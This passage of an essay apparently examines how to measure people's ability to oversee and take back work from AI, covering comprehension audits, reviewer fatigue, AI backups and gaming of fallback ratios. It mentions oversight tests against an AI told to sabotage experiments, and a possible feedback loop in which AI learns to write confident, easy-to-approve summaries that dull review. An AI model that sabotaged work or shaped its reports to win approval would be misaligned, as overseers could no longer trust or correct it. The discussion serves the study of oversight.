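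Companies publish measures of AI's share of AI research. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development work as of August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the result. OpenAI reports how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths, but a person who intervenes because a program crashed may not know why it crashed.

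*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a wider set of metrics for the extent of automation and its effect on oversight. One would test whether a company's oversight catches an AI system that has been told to sabotage experiments. Another would examine past defects to see how severe they were, how long they went undetected, and how much human and automated review they had received. Both metrics measure people and automatic monitors together, so a good monitor could hide a human reviewer's weakness, as a good checker does for the payment team.

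Bodkin and colleagues propose an indicator that comes closer to measuring human ability. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a finished piece of research work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. The staff have to explain it without AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They need a thorough understanding of the design, of how the implementation behaves and of the process behind it, and a good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody can do so reliably. Someone on the team must understand each key aspect, but no one person has to understand them all. If the staff fail, work on that contribution stops until they can show they understand it, and after repeated failures a unit's right to release anything can be suspended.

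The share of audits passed each quarter would be a useful trend to publish. It would measure whether people understand AI's work, but someone can explain a program well without being able to write the next one. It would therefore fit better in a ratio that measures people's ability to supervise AI than in one that measures their ability to replace it.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

If supervising AI reduces people's ability to supervise it, available capacity will fall in the jobs meant to keep AI under control. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is happening with AI agents. Users have to pursue their own goals while approving an agent's actions, keeping track of its plan and anticipating side effects. The agent also produces material faster than they can read it. They therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests, and get less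 practice at checking work critically.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that a system has done well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which give reviewers less reason to look closely. This feedback loop is plausible, but they describe it only as a possibility and do not show it operating.

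Some of the evidence for mental decline is also weak. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays and found reduced connectivity in those using a language model. Margondai and colleagues treat the same study as suggestive at most, because it had only 54 participants, had not been peer-reviewed, and was the subject of a published comment that described problems in its analysis and reporting.

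Mitchell and colleagues suggest measurements that could test their claim. An organisation could plant known errors in an agent's work, check whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and check whether people stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. The last two measures are easy to collect between withdrawal tests, but each is ambiguous on its own. Faster reviews may mean that reviewers have become better at the job, so the planted errors are needed to tell improvement from neglect.

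### Skills that deserve to lapse

One objection is that most lost skills do not matter. Sharma and colleagues do not consider someone disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, because they can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. Earlier tools also give grounds for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two pooled analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. They argue for redesigning the human role around specifying, checking and overseeing work, rather than defending its present form.

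The list of functions to measure should be short, because people may not need every skill that automation replaces. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) uses the term "governable dependence" for reliance that is visible, suits a person's role and preserves the abilities the role still needs. Navigating by the stars may be unnecessary for a hiker but worth keeping on some ships. Redesigning jobs around checking and oversight would not remove the need for a measure, because those skills can decline too. Calculators may be a poor guide to the effects of generative AI, since they left people to work out what to calculate, whereas a language model can also do the reasoning and writing. Margondai and colleagues call this difference a hypothesis with limited support so far.

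The list would still involve political choices. Engineers can estimate how many hours of work a water supply needs, but they cannot decide whether a society should also keep enough judges or teachers who can work without AI.

### Another AI as the fallback

A second AI system will often be a better fallback than a person. It doesn't lose the ability to do the work, and it can handle the full volume at once. For an ordinary outage, a second system may be enough if the two fail independently. If each were down 1 percent of the time, both would be down at once 0.01 percent of the time. But if a tenth of each system's downtime came from a shared cause that stopped both, that figure would rise to about 0.11 percent, eleven times as much.

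A backup AI helps less if people want to take work back from AI altogether, for example because they have found a flaw that many models share. Changing suppliers would leave them just as dependent on AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have no choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read the output of another. If both copies have the same blind spot, nobody will notice the mistakes it causes. An assessor could report one ratio that includes independent AI backups and another for people alone, so a government can see which kind of failure it is prepared for.

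### Work beyond people's ability to check

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that errors become harder to detect as AI improves, because its output looks more convincing. For some work, human reviewers may eventually add nothing, however much they practise. Continuing to train them would then be expensive and give false reassurance.

This objection may well be right about supervision, and testing reviewers would show whether it is. Reviewers who could not tell faulty work from sound work would score a d′ near zero, and the organisation would have to rely on other safeguards or limit what the AI may do. Replacing the AI is less demanding, because a hospital without it only has to treat patients to an acceptable standard, as hospitals did before they had AI, rather than match its accuracy. The danger is greater where a system has been rebuilt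 so that only AI can run it. A power grid that needs thousands of adjustments a second has no human fallback unless its designers keep a simpler mode that people can operate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to people, though they expect that measures that sacrifice value will give people incentives to get around them.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the more optimistic objection that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They doubt that training on user preferences can substitute for those advances, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when such answers make them less sceptical. If AI does become reliably safe, the case for paying for human fallback will be weaker, but the evidence of that safety would have to come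 from tests of the AI.

### Gaming the ratio

Once a regulator sets a target for the ratio, organisations may raise it without improving anyone's ability. In the first table, the payment function has a ratio of 0.30. If its managers decided that a minimum service required only 100 hours of repairs a day instead of 400, the ratio would rise to 1.20. They could also split a weak function into several that look stronger, test only their best staff or choose easy cases.

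Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measures of reviewers' behaviour have this weakness, and add that employers could use the data for surveillance or performance reviews. An independent assessor can remove some opportunities for gaming by setting the minimum service, choosing who takes the test and keeping the cases secret. Publishing the hours behind each ratio would expose a sudden change in the requirement. Gaming would still be possible, but a regulator could reduce the temptation by responding to a low ratio first with help with training, and penalising only organisations that conceal results or fail to act on them.

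### Ability without power or will

People who could take work back from AI may not be allowed to, or may not want to. A company that returned to human labour could lose its customers to competitors that kept using AI. Countries face the same problem with their rivals, so Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI would need international coordination. A skill test also doesn't show who has the authority to stop a system, or whether a court or a minister would overrule a decision to stop it.

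People can lose the will to do work themselves before they lose the ability. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, writes that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive. Claude users gave more thumbs up than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so some people may welcome the reliance that others want to measure.

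One response is to measure power directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases its metrics, for individuals and for humanity as a whole, on people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals. But the metrics are designed as an objective for an AI system to pursue, and they leave out people's ability to influence the power of others, which is central to politics.

A low fallback ratio is stronger evidence that control has been lost than a high one is that control remains. People who cannot run a critical function cannot safely take it back, whatever the law says, but people who can run it may still be prevented from taking it back. An organisation could test more of the steps involved in taking back control by occasionally running a function without AI for a day, at a time when it could safely switch the system back on. It should record who gave the order, how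 long staff took to carry it out, and whether anyone with a commercial or political interest tried to stop them.
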